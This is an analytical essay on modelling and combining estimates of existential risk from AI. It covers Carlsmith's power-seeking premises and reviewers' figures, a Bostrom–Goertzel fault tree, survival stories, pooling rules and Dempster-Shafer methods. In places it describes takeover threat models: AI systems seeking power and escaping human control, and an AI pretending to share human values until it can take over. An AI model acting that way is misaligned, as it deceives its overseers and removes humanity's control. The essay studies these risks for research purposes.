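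A concerned participant called Teshi described the two approaches as "default-success" and "default-failure". Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, multiply their probabilities and get a small chance of extinction. Concerned participants list the things that must go right for humanity to survive, do the same and get a small chance of survival. With four steps at 50% each, the first method gives a 6% chance of extinction and the second a 94% chance, so the difference comes mostly from the choice of what to list.

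The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Sceptics doubted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. Concerned participants thought past cases were a poor guide to something so new. This difference helps explain why the evaluators' question was the best shared crux, since answering it would test a theoretical claim by observation.

This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it directly. The evidence for it is mainly participants' comments and how little each group would learn from the other's experts changing their minds. A broad difference in outlook should also show up on subjects other than AI. It did to some extent in the 2022 tournament, where experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every extinction risk, including nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. But the difference was much larger for AI, so a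 general tendency to expect disaster can't be the whole explanation. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest repeating the exercise on an equally divisive topic, and checking whether people who trust long theoretical arguments make better or worse forecasts.

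## Can probability models show where estimates part?

The sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 project multiplied probabilities from different lists of steps, so nobody could compare their numbers directly. With a probability model, everyone works from the same list. More than thirty people have filled in a model much simpler than MTAIR's.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith wrote that model while working at Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), he estimated the chance that AI systems would escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He focused on systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as scientific research or military strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. He called these APS systems, for "advanced, planning,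 strategically aware".

Each of his six premises assumes that the earlier ones are true, and all have a deadline of 2070:

- **Timelines (65%).** It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
- **Incentives (80%).** There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
- **Alignment difficulty (40%).** It is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
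- **High-impact failures (65%).** Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause, for example, more than $1 trillion of damage.
- **Disempowerment (40%).** The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
- **Catastrophe (95%).** This loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

The total is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. A change of that size doesn't require a dramatic change of mind about any single premise. Raising each of the first five by about a seventh, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, is enough to reach 10%. If only the figure for disempowerment changed, it would have to rise from 40% to 78%. Carlsmith did consider raising that one. In a written exchange with Nate Soares of MIRI, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*,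 he said it should perhaps reflect a closer link between worlds where AI does a trillion dollars of damage and worlds where it takes over completely.

### The reviewers' answers

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities, and explained in *Alignment report reviewer questions* that the claims were imprecise and that it wanted only "a loose sense" of their views. Twelve reviewers allowed their answers to appear in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, and Carlsmith discussed the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

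All figures in the table are percentages. The "product" is a person's answers multiplied together, and the "stated total" is the overall probability they gave.

| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5.1 | 5 |
| Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | 69 | over 77 |
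| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 | 9 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 1.7 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
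| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 0.2 | 1 |

Soares preferred a three-step version, and his six answers are quick guesses from his exchange with Carlsmith. The table leaves out an anonymous computer scientist who skipped one premise, gave mostly upper or lower limits for the others, and put the total below 0.001%.

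The highest total is more than three million times the lowest, but most of that range comes from the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate. He wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and doubted that humans could permanently lose power. Without his estimate, the highest total in the table is about 190 times the lowest. One reader of *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* laughed at Thorstad's figure. Another replied that extreme probabilities aren't wrong in principle, but suggested that when numbers will be multiplied, people should perhaps be more hesitant to give a very low one than a very high one. A single answer of 0.1% cuts the total a thousandfold, while an answer of 99.9% hardly affects it.

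The model is most useful for comparing people whose overall estimates agree. The philosopher David Wallace and the anonymous engineer both put the risk at 2%. Wallace thought it 10% likely that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, and 95% likely that misaligned ones would then do enormous damage. The engineer gave these 90% and 10%. If both learned that APS systems were feasible, the product of Wallace's probabilities would rise from 1.7% to 17%, and the engineer's from 2.3% to 2.5%.

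### Which premise accounts for the gap?

Logarithms turn the ratio between two people's totals into a sum. If A's answers are a₁ to a₆ and B's are b₁ to b₆, then

log(P_A / P_B) = log(a₁ / b₁) + log(a₂ / b₂) + … + log(a₆ / b₆)

Each term is one premise's contribution to the gap. A negative term means B gave the higher answer for that premise. The table uses base-10 logarithms, so a contribution of 1 is a tenfold difference.

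| Premise | Kokotajlo ÷ Garfinkel | Log | Carlsmith ÷ superforecasters | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 2.57 | 0.41 | 0.81 | −0.09 |
| Incentives | 1.13 | 0.05 | 0.89 | −0.05 |
| Alignment difficulty | 5.00 | 0.70 | 0.69 | −0.16 |
| High-impact failures | 1.80 | 0.26 | 2.60 | 0.41 |
| Disempowerment | 3.17 | 0.50 | 8.00 | 0.90 |
| Catastrophe | 1.31 | 0.12 | 2.38 | 0.38 |
| Product | 108 | 2.03 | 25 | 1.39 |

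The disempowerment premise accounts for about 65% of the net gap between Carlsmith's estimate and the superforecasters'. The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than he did. They thought powerful planning systems were likely and considered alignment harder than he did, but they expected people to limit the damage and keep control. This fits the results of the 2022 tournament.

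Daniel Kokotajlo and Ben Garfinkel differ on every premise. They differ most on alignment difficulty, which accounts for about a third of their gap on a log scale. If Garfinkel accepted Kokotajlo's probability for that premise alone, the product of his probabilities would rise from 0.4% to 2%. If Kokotajlo accepted Garfinkel's, his product would fall from 44% to 9%. If both became certain that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, their products would be 57% for Kokotajlo and 1.4% for Garfinkel. The ratio between them would fall from 108 to 42, but the difference would grow from 43 to 55 percentage points.

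The same method works for a group, here the eight reviewers who answered all six premises and whose figures aren't dominated by one or two extreme answers (all the reviewers except Soares, Wallace and Thorstad). A premise's share of the spread in their totals is the covariance between its logarithm and the total's logarithm, divided by the variance of the total's logarithm. This group had no single crux. Disempowerment and alignment difficulty each account for about 25% of the spread, timelines for 20%, high-impact failures for 17%, catastrophe for 11% and incentives for only 2%.

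The variance of those totals is also about twice what it would be if a person's answers to different premises were unrelated, because people who gave a low answer to one premise tended to give low answers to others. Eight people are too few to establish a pattern, but their answers suggest that a general optimism or pessimism affects several answers at once, much as the 2023 project's organisers suspected.

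Medians also make the comparison with the superforecasters less exact than the one between two individuals. Multiplying the superforecasters' median answers to each premise gives 0.2%, but the median of their overall estimates was 1%. The two can differ without anyone making a mistake. Suppose three people answer two premises with 10% and 90%, 90% and 10%, and 10% and 10%. Their overall estimates are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median is 9%. But the median answer to each premise is 10%, and multiplying those gives 1%.

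The final premise is also partly an ethical question. The superforecasters gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and Carlsmith saw little reason to defer to forecasters on that question. Leaving out this premise reduces the ratio between his estimate and theirs from 25 to about 10. He became somewhat less confident in his own view after seeing the results, but the superforecasters' written arguments hadn't moved him much.

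### Bostrom and Goertzel in one model

Modellers can also estimate probabilities from people's published arguments. In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (2017), Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy did this for Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had criticised Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They used a fault tree, a diagram from engineering that traces a failure back to the events that would cause it. Barrett and Baum had developed the tree in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016).

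The simplified tree has six events, all of which must happen. Superintelligence must be possible, someone must create an AI that improves itself, and people must fail to contain it. They must also fail to give it safe goals, it must fail to develop safe goals by itself, and no other agent must deter it from acting dangerously. Baum and colleagues set three of these probabilities to 100% because Bostrom and Goertzel's disagreement didn't concern them. They assigned numbers to the other three:

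| Event | Bostrom's view | Goertzel's view | Bostrom | Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | An AI may pretend to share human values until it is strong enough to take over | An AI will reveal its bad values before it learns to deceive people | 60% | 50% |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | Human values are very hard to instil | They are harder to learn than most concepts, but not extraordinarily hard | 90% | 40% |
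| The AI fails to give itself safe goals | An AI will protect the goals it already has | Superintelligent minds may converge on similar values | 95% | 50% |
| All three | | | 51% | 10% |

On a logarithmic scale, half of the fivefold gap comes from disagreement about people's ability to instil safe goals, 39% from disagreement about the AI's own development of goals, and only 11% from disagreement about containment. But Baum and colleagues chose the numbers behind this breakdown, and Bostrom or Goertzel might have put the main disagreement somewhere else. For example, Baum and colleagues limited the difference over containment to ten points because many other things affect whether containment works, such as how quickly the AI improves.

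Baum and colleagues combined the two sets of numbers, weighted by how plausible they found each argument, and got 25%. They called this a likely overestimate because they doubted it was certain that anyone would create a self-improving AI. They also warned that the figure could be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and considered the details of the analysis more valuable than the total.

One of those details is confinement, which means cutting an AI off from the outside world. Bostrom had proposed an isolated international project, while Goertzel thought an AI would be safer if it developed in contact with many people. Confinement should make failed containment less likely, but it could also give the AI fewer chances to learn human values. Suppose it cut the chance of failed containment by a third but doubled the chance of unsafe goals, capped at 100%. Bostrom's total would fall from 51%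 to 38%, because he already thought unsafe goals were likely. Goertzel's would rise from 10% to 13%. So they could disagree about whether to confine an AI even if they agreed about the effects.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite end. These three philosophers ask how humanity could survive AI for the next few thousand years, and what could go wrong with each route. They count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction, but not AI systems merely gaining political control. They discuss four "survival stories", any one of which would be enough:

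- **Technical plateau.** Scientists never manage to build AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. This fails if AI systems can keep improving one another, or if millions of systems with roughly human abilities turn out to be dangerous enough.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research. Countries would first have to agree that AI threatens everyone, and then keep the ban for thousands of years although each could gain by breaking it.
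- **Alignment.** Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. Competition for resources, or people's attempts to control the systems, could bring the two sides into conflict.
- **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable AI systems that would destroy humanity. More powerful systems need more reliable safeguards, and over a long enough time there may be many periods when new abilities outpace them.

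The probability of destruction is the chance that the first story fails, times the chance that the second fails if the first has failed, and so on. If each story has a 50% chance of success, the probability of destruction is 6.25%. It is 66% if each has a 10% chance of success, and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that it is hard to reach an estimate below 5% without great confidence in some of the stories. If there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus saves humanity, alignment or oversight must have at least a 75% chance of working in the remaining cases to keep the estimate at or below 5%. The arithmetic is correct, but a sceptic might have good reasons for such confidence, so the argument still depends on how serious the challenges to each story are.

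Their optimist, at 90%, thinks destruction 6,561 times less likely than their pessimist, at 10%, does. They mistakenly describe this as the ratio between the two probabilities of survival, which are 99.99% and 34% and so differ only by a factor of about three. As this example shows, comparing logarithms of P(doom) magnifies differences between people who think doom is unlikely and hides differences between people who think it is likely. Someone whose P(doom) rises from 90% to 99% has barely moved on a logarithmic scale, but now thinks survival is a tenth as likely.

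The list of stories may also be incomplete. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, gives the example of a world with many superhuman AI systems, where well-aligned ones might restrain the others. That would save humanity without a plateau, universal alignment or human oversight. Leaving out such ways to survive makes the estimate of catastrophe too high, while a model such as Carlsmith's gives too low an estimate because it leaves out some routes to catastrophe. Dung suggests using the first method for an upper bound and the second for a lower bound.

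In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accepted that their figure is an upper bound and were willing to add Dung's story as a fifth, but they doubted that the overestimate is large. They compared their list of stories to a list of reasons why a friend might miss a party. An unlisted reason is always possible, but it would be odd if that were usually the explanation. The analogy is weak because it relies on our experience of friends missing parties, and we have no such experience of civilisations surviving superintelligence.

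In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) shows how much unknown stories could lower the total. Adding one catch-all story with a 50% chance of success halves the 6.25% to about 3.1%. If the catch-all turns out to contain four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the total falls to 0.4%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for choosing the catch-all's probability, so any total depends on an arbitrary assumption.

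Even so, the model can explain why people want incompatible policies. Someone who relies on oversight wants to prevent accidents, while someone who relies on a ban may expect accidents to persuade governments to impose one. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Without that disaster, nobody bans more powerful AI, and a system released in 2040 destroys humanity. They want researchers to plan how to turn an accident into support for a ban, but they don't recommend causing or allowing one.

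### Does multiplying make the total too low?

A long list of required steps can produce a low total probability even when nobody feels confident about any of them. Suppose someone doesn't know whether each of six things will happen, and so gives each a 50% chance. The risk of catastrophe is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, if catastrophe requires all six, but 98.4% if survival requires all six.

In his exchange with Carlsmith, Soares argued that this "multi-stage fallacy" largely explained the 5%. People who try to look reasonably uncertain give middling answers to every premise, and the product then depends mostly on how many premises there are. Carlsmith had tried to guard against this by restating the argument in terms of survival and with three premises instead of six. The three-premise version also gave about 5%. Soares replied that the survival version still let any single success save humanity, so it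 was the same calculation in reverse. Any single success also saves humanity in the survival stories, because destruction requires all four to fail.

Soares wanted an estimate in which survival required several conditions to hold. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take alignment seriously and handle it competently. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Numbers that sound just as moderate can therefore lead to a P(doom) of 77.5%, though these weren't Soares's own estimates.

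Carlsmith answered that some claims do require many things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it is right to multiply the probabilities. He also doubted that humanity needs all three of Soares's conditions to survive. For example, it might survive with less than 20 years. If survival is certain when all three hold (a 22.5% chance) and 40% likely otherwise, the overall chance of survival is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.4, or 53.5%.

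Carlsmith has the better argument about the structure. An AI takeover almost has to include powerful AI, very damaging failures and a loss of control, so most of his premises are close to necessary. He acknowledged exceptions, such as people failing at alignment even though it is easy, but didn't think they made up most of the risk. Soares's conditions would help humanity survive, but they are much further from being necessary.

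Soares has a stronger case about dependence between steps. If the third or fourth premise has already come true, something is probably wrong with the world that makes the next one more likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments and companies are incompetent, and that each of six failures has a 90% chance of happening if they are and a 10% chance if they are not. At the outset, each failure has a 50% chance, and multiplying these figures gives 1.6%. But the correct probabilities, each conditional on the earlier failures, are 50%, 82%, 89%, 90%, 90% and 90%, and their product is 27%.

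In that example, dependence between the failures also brings the two framings closer together. The risk is 27% if catastrophe requires all six failures and 73% if any one is enough, compared with 1.6% and 98.4% if the failures are independent. The remaining difference comes entirely from how many failures the model requires, so more careful estimates of the conditional probabilities will not remove it.

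Grossi makes a similar point about the survival stories. People may need aligned AI systems to oversee dangerous ones, so if alignment has failed, half of the hoped-for methods of oversight may have failed with it. Lowering oversight's chance of success from 50% to 25% raises the total risk from 6.25% to 9.4%. A failed ban might also raise the risk, if safety research lost its funding while AI continued to improve.

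There is some evidence that people underestimate dependence between premises. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he put the risk at 65%. Soares's quick answers came to 69% with six steps and 77% with three, and he suspected that he had made the mistake he was warning about. These differences are only suggestive, because a stated total can include routes to catastrophe that the premises exclude. Most of the other reviewers' stated totals closely match the products of their answers, which could mean that their answers were coherent or that they got the totals by multiplying.

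Asking for one overall number doesn't solve the problem either. In the online discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith pointed out that people who don't break a claim into parts may overlook how many things it requires. But a low total can also look more modest than it is. Another reader of the report remarked that putting the risk of disaster at 5% means being about 95% confident that there won't be one, which seemed like a lot. The reviewers used the same six premises and reached totals from almost zero to well over a half, so the premises alone don't determine the answer.

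### Replacing single numbers with distributions

A person who gives a premise a 50% probability may think it is nearly certain in some possible worlds and nearly impossible in others. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates (2022) therefore replaced single probabilities with distributions over possible values. Repeatedly drawing a value for each premise and multiplying the values together produces a range of estimates of the overall risk. Bates's best single estimate of the risk from out-of-control AGI was 1.6%, but Bates thought it more important that the risk in our world is more likely than not below 3%.

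A small example shows how most worlds can be safe when the average is alarming. Suppose catastrophe requires two steps, and each is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance. That gives four equally likely worlds:

| Chance of the first step | Chance of the second step | Risk in this world |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 2% | 98% | 1.96% |
| 98% | 2% | 1.96% |
| 98% | 98% | 96.04% |

Three of the four worlds have a risk below 2%, but the average is 25%. If people don't know which world they live in, their probability of catastrophe is 25%, because they have a one-in-four chance of being in the world where it is almost certain. It would be a mistake for them to plan as if the risk were 2%, even though the "actual" risk in their world is probably below that.

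Bates's estimate of 1.6% comes from a geometric mean, a rule for combining probabilities that gives much less weight to the dangerous worlds than an ordinary average does. In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, one reader asked what could justify applying this rule to possible worlds. Another considered it a good default, with a number of exceptions, for combining the forecasts of equally well-informed people. The objection is strong, because the ordinary average is correct for one person's uncertainty about which risk they face, and a rule that works for combining several people's opinions of one risk doesn't automatically apply there.

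The method also needs some account of how the steps depend on one another. Drawing each answer separately could combine Wallace's 10% for timelines with the engineer's 10% for high-impact failures, producing a very low estimate of risk that neither of them holds. Each reviewer's answers tended to be high or low together, so mixing them at random would understate the spread of the reviewers' totals.

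Bates makes a stronger case about how to use the result. A funder can't tell from an average of 25% whether every world is moderately dangerous or one in four is disastrous. In the second case, research that reveals which world we live in could be extremely valuable, and Bates recommended spending much more on it.

Readers criticised the essay because distributions for the individual steps still leave out uncertainty about the model's structure. That uncertainty can matter more than all the uncertainty about the numbers. Suppose someone gives each of six steps a 50% probability and is 90% sure that catastrophe requires all six, but sees a 10% chance that survival requires all six instead. Their estimate of catastrophe is then 0.9 × 1.6% + 0.1 × 98.4%, or about 11%, seven times the estimate from the first structure alone.

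## How should conflicting estimates be combined or represented?

Eleven of Carlsmith's reviewers gave overall probabilities of catastrophe, ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%. A single figure for the group depends heavily on the rule used to pool their answers. The table counts Soares's "over 77%" as 77%.

| Pooling rule | All eleven reviewers | Without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 18.3% | 20.1% |
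| Median | 3.5% | 6.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.4% | 7.4% |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean of odds uses each person's odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. It multiplies the odds of all n people, takes the nth root, and turns the result back into a probability:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

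pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

Logarithmic pooling extends the geometric mean of odds to questions with more than two possible outcomes. It takes the geometric mean of everyone's probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on forming beliefs under practical constraints, explains that the two methods give the same answer when there are only two outcomes.

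In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics initially put the risk at about 0.1% and the concerned group at about 25%. The arithmetic mean and the median of these estimates are both 12.6%. The geometric mean of their odds (1/999 and 1/3) is about 1/55, which is a probability of 1.8%. The same two estimates can therefore be correctly summarised as a risk of about one in eight or one in 56, depending on how they are combined.

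### What each rule assumes

The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the two groups has weighed everything relevant, the other has nothing to add, and you can't tell which is which. There is then a 50% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 50% chance that it is 25%. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this argument and adds that probabilities are the right scale for decisions. The benefit of a precaution is proportional to the risk, so the chance that the worried group is right should dominate the calculation.

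The arithmetic mean gives the same total whether or not a survey splits an outcome into parts. Suppose one expert puts extinction at 10% and permanent disempowerment at 1%, while another says 1% and 10%. Both put the total risk at 11%. If the survey asks only about the total, the arithmetic mean and logarithmic pooling both give 11%. If it asks about the two outcomes separately, the arithmetic mean still gives a total of 11%, but logarithmic pooling gives 6.6%.

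One argument for the geometric mean is that people who give very low probabilities sometimes have good reasons. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and each divides nearly all the probability between the two beds they haven't checked. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed. The normalized geometric mean gives that bed about 95%, while the arithmetic mean gives it only 50%.

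But a very low answer may also come from overconfidence, and the geometric mean gives it the same weight either way. Leaving out Thorstad triples the reviewers' pooled figure. If he had given an answer a thousand times lower, the figure would have fallen from 2.4% to 1.3%, while the arithmetic mean and the median would have stayed the same.

Extreme answers have little effect on the median, but it is unstable when a group has split into camps. If eleven people say 0.1% and eleven say 25%, the median is 12.6%, a figure nobody believes. Adding one more person would move it to 0.1% or 25%, depending on which camp they joined.

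According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, logarithmic pooling, which uses the geometric mean, has typically beaten the arithmetic mean on real-world data. Readers of *Average probabilities, not log odds* replied that the median and the average of log odds had both done better than the mean on the forecasting site Metaculus. These results are a good reason to use these methods for ordinary forecasting questions, but a weaker reason to use them for AI catastrophe, where nobody can check whether the people with the lowest estimates know something others don't or are merely confident.

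### What happens when new evidence arrives

Logarithmic pooling is externally Bayesian. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) defines a pooling rule as externally Bayesian if it gives the same answer whether the experts pool their opinions and then update the result on new evidence, or each update first and then pool.

Suppose everyone learns of a result that is ten times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when one isn't. Each person's odds rise tenfold, which takes the sceptics from 0.1% to 1% and the concerned group from 25% to 77%.

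| | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 59% | 39% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 15% | 15% |

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, point out that a rule without this property can be manipulated, because someone who controls the evidence could release it before or after a panel reports, depending on which answer they prefer.

The mean's 59% can also be justified, though. The concerned group thought the result more likely than the sceptics did, so seeing it occur is a reason to trust that group more. Updating the pooled figure has the same effect as raising the concerned group's weight from 50% to 76% and then averaging the two groups' new opinions. That is the right response for someone who thinks one group is right and wants to know which.

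External Bayesianity also applies only to evidence whose strength everyone agrees on. In the 2023 project, participants disagreed about whether rapid economic growth would indicate higher or lower risk. For evidence like that, no pooling rule can guarantee the same result whether estimates are pooled before or after updating.

No rule for combining estimates has every desirable property. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a proof that no formula is both externally Bayesian and consistent when outcomes are split into parts, except trivial ones such as adopting a single expert's opinion.

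### When not to average

Sometimes the right combined estimate lies outside the range of the experts' estimates. Suppose two people both start at 10%, and each then finds separate evidence that raises their estimate to 25%. Each piece of evidence has tripled the odds, from 1:9 to 1:3. Someone who has both pieces should triple the odds twice, reaching 1:1, or 50%, whereas any average of the two estimates would be 25%.

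Dietrich and List recommend multiplying people's probabilities when they are based on private information, and taking a geometric average when people have the same information but interpret it differently. AI researchers are probably closer to the second situation, because many of them rely on the same few authors. Multiplying their probabilities would count the same arguments several times and push the pooled estimate too far from its starting point.

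There are also good reasons not to pool estimates at all. If one person's "doom" includes disempowerment and another's doesn't, the average of their estimates isn't an estimate of either outcome. And if a government wants to know whether different advisers would give it different advice, it needs their individual estimates, which pooling removes.

Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), conclude that no one strategy suits every occasion. One option they discuss is to keep the disagreement as a range, which for the two groups would be 0.1% to 25%. That is enough for some decisions. A precaution worth taking at a risk of 0.1% is worth taking anywhere in the range, and one that makes sense only above 30% isn't worth taking. If a precaution makes sense only above 5%, the government has to decide whose reasoning is better, and a pooling rule would only hide that choice.

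### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

A range of estimates shows how far apart people are, but not how much evidence any of them has. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes asking people directly how much evidence they have. Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that probability represents randomness well but ignorance badly, and that most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes from ignorance.

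Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, describe a machine that has failed because of one of three components. An expert gives the first component a 30% chance of being the cause and knows nothing about the other two. Under a common convention, the analyst would give those two 35% each, which is much more precise than the expert's knowledge justifies.

Lohn's own example is a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden. He distinguishes three questions about the next roll:

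- **How certain can you be of a star?** You know of one star on six sides, so the answer is 1/6, or 17%. Lohn calls this Belief, the strength of the evidence in favour.
- **How plausible is a star?** Only two sides are definitely blank, so the answer is 4/6, or 67%. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against.
- **How probable is a star?** One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so a reasonable estimate is 1/3, or 33%.

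The difference between Belief and Plausibility is ignorance, which in the die example is the three hidden sides. An expert on AI risk would similarly give three numbers that add up to one: certainty in catastrophe (C), certainty in no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). For the die, the corresponding numbers are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability as C / (C + N), which leaves ignorance out.

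He then shows that the two groups from the 2023 project could have had equal Belief in catastrophe.

| | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

In this example, both groups see the same tiny amount of evidence for catastrophe. The sceptics also see a lot of evidence against it, while the concerned group sees almost none and admits to knowing very little. Their estimates differ 250-fold, but arguing about the evidence *for* catastrophe would not bring them closer.

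Lohn doesn't think this is what the groups believed. The concerned participants thought that more intelligent species had driven others extinct, and the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. He infers from these arguments that the concerned group would have a high C and the sceptics a high N. Nobody asked either group for the three numbers, so the real figures are unknown.

The example also depends heavily on his formula for probability. Thierry Denœux's *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions* (2007) describes another standard conversion, which divides ignorance equally among the possible outcomes, so the probability of catastrophe is C + I/2. The same triplets would then give 25% for the sceptics and 50% for the concerned group. Two groups with equal Belief could still reach 0.1% and 25%, but only if the sceptics' ignorance were at most 0.2%. So whether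 the sceptics count as half ignorant or almost completely sure depends on the formula, and few respondents would have one in mind.

### Combining two experts

In the most famous example of this kind of reasoning, a courtroom witness who is 80% reliable accuses someone. You then have 80% Belief in the accused's guilt but no evidence of innocence, because an unreliable witness may still be right. Experts can disagree more directly, and Lohn describes two rules for combining their triplets.

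Suppose expert A is 15% certain of catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain, and both assign everything else to "no catastrophe". Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. Both rules begin by multiplying:

- Both say catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- Both say no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other numbers by 0.71 so that they add up to one, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0].

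The experts might instead mean that they are ignorant about the remaining 85% and 80%. Or an analyst might consider each expert only 30% reliable, multiply their certainties by 0.3 and assign the rest to ignorance. Lohn works through all three cases.

| What the experts' 15% and 20% mean | Rule | Belief | No catastrophe | Ignorance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | Either | 32% | 0% | 68% | 100% |
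| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 95.8% | 0% | 4.2% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 68% | 29% | 32% |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 41.9% | 50.3% | 58% |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 40.8% | 51.6% | 59% |

The combined Belief ranges from 3% to 32%, depending mostly on how the analyst reads the original answers. This supports Lohn's complaint that a bare percentage is ambiguous. Analysts therefore can't safely convert existing survey answers into triplets and would have to ask people again.

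### Problems with the rules

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. Denœux quotes Arthur Dempster's warning that the opinions of people with overlapping experiences aren't independent. If ten people base their views on the same essay, and each assigns 15% Belief to catastrophe and leaves the rest uncommitted, Dempster's rule gives a combined Belief of 80%. Denœux's "cautious rule" avoids this error, because combining a piece of evidence with itself leaves it unchanged.

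Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who have read the same material. For the two experts with 30% reliability, it gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], close to what each of them said. The rule's main advantage is external Bayesianity, which means that pooling and updating can be done in either order with the same result. Lohn wrongly defines it in a footnote as meaning that the order of combining experts doesn't matter. That order can matter, because someone who pools A with B, and then pools the result equally with C, gives C half the total weight, as with ordinary averaging.

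In the case without ignorance, Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, which is lower than either expert's answer. Besides independence, this result assumes that both experts started at 50%, so their answers of 15% and 20% reflect separate evidence against catastrophe. If they had started at 5%, the same answers would mean that both had found evidence *for* catastrophe, and Bayes' theorem would give a combined probability of 46%.

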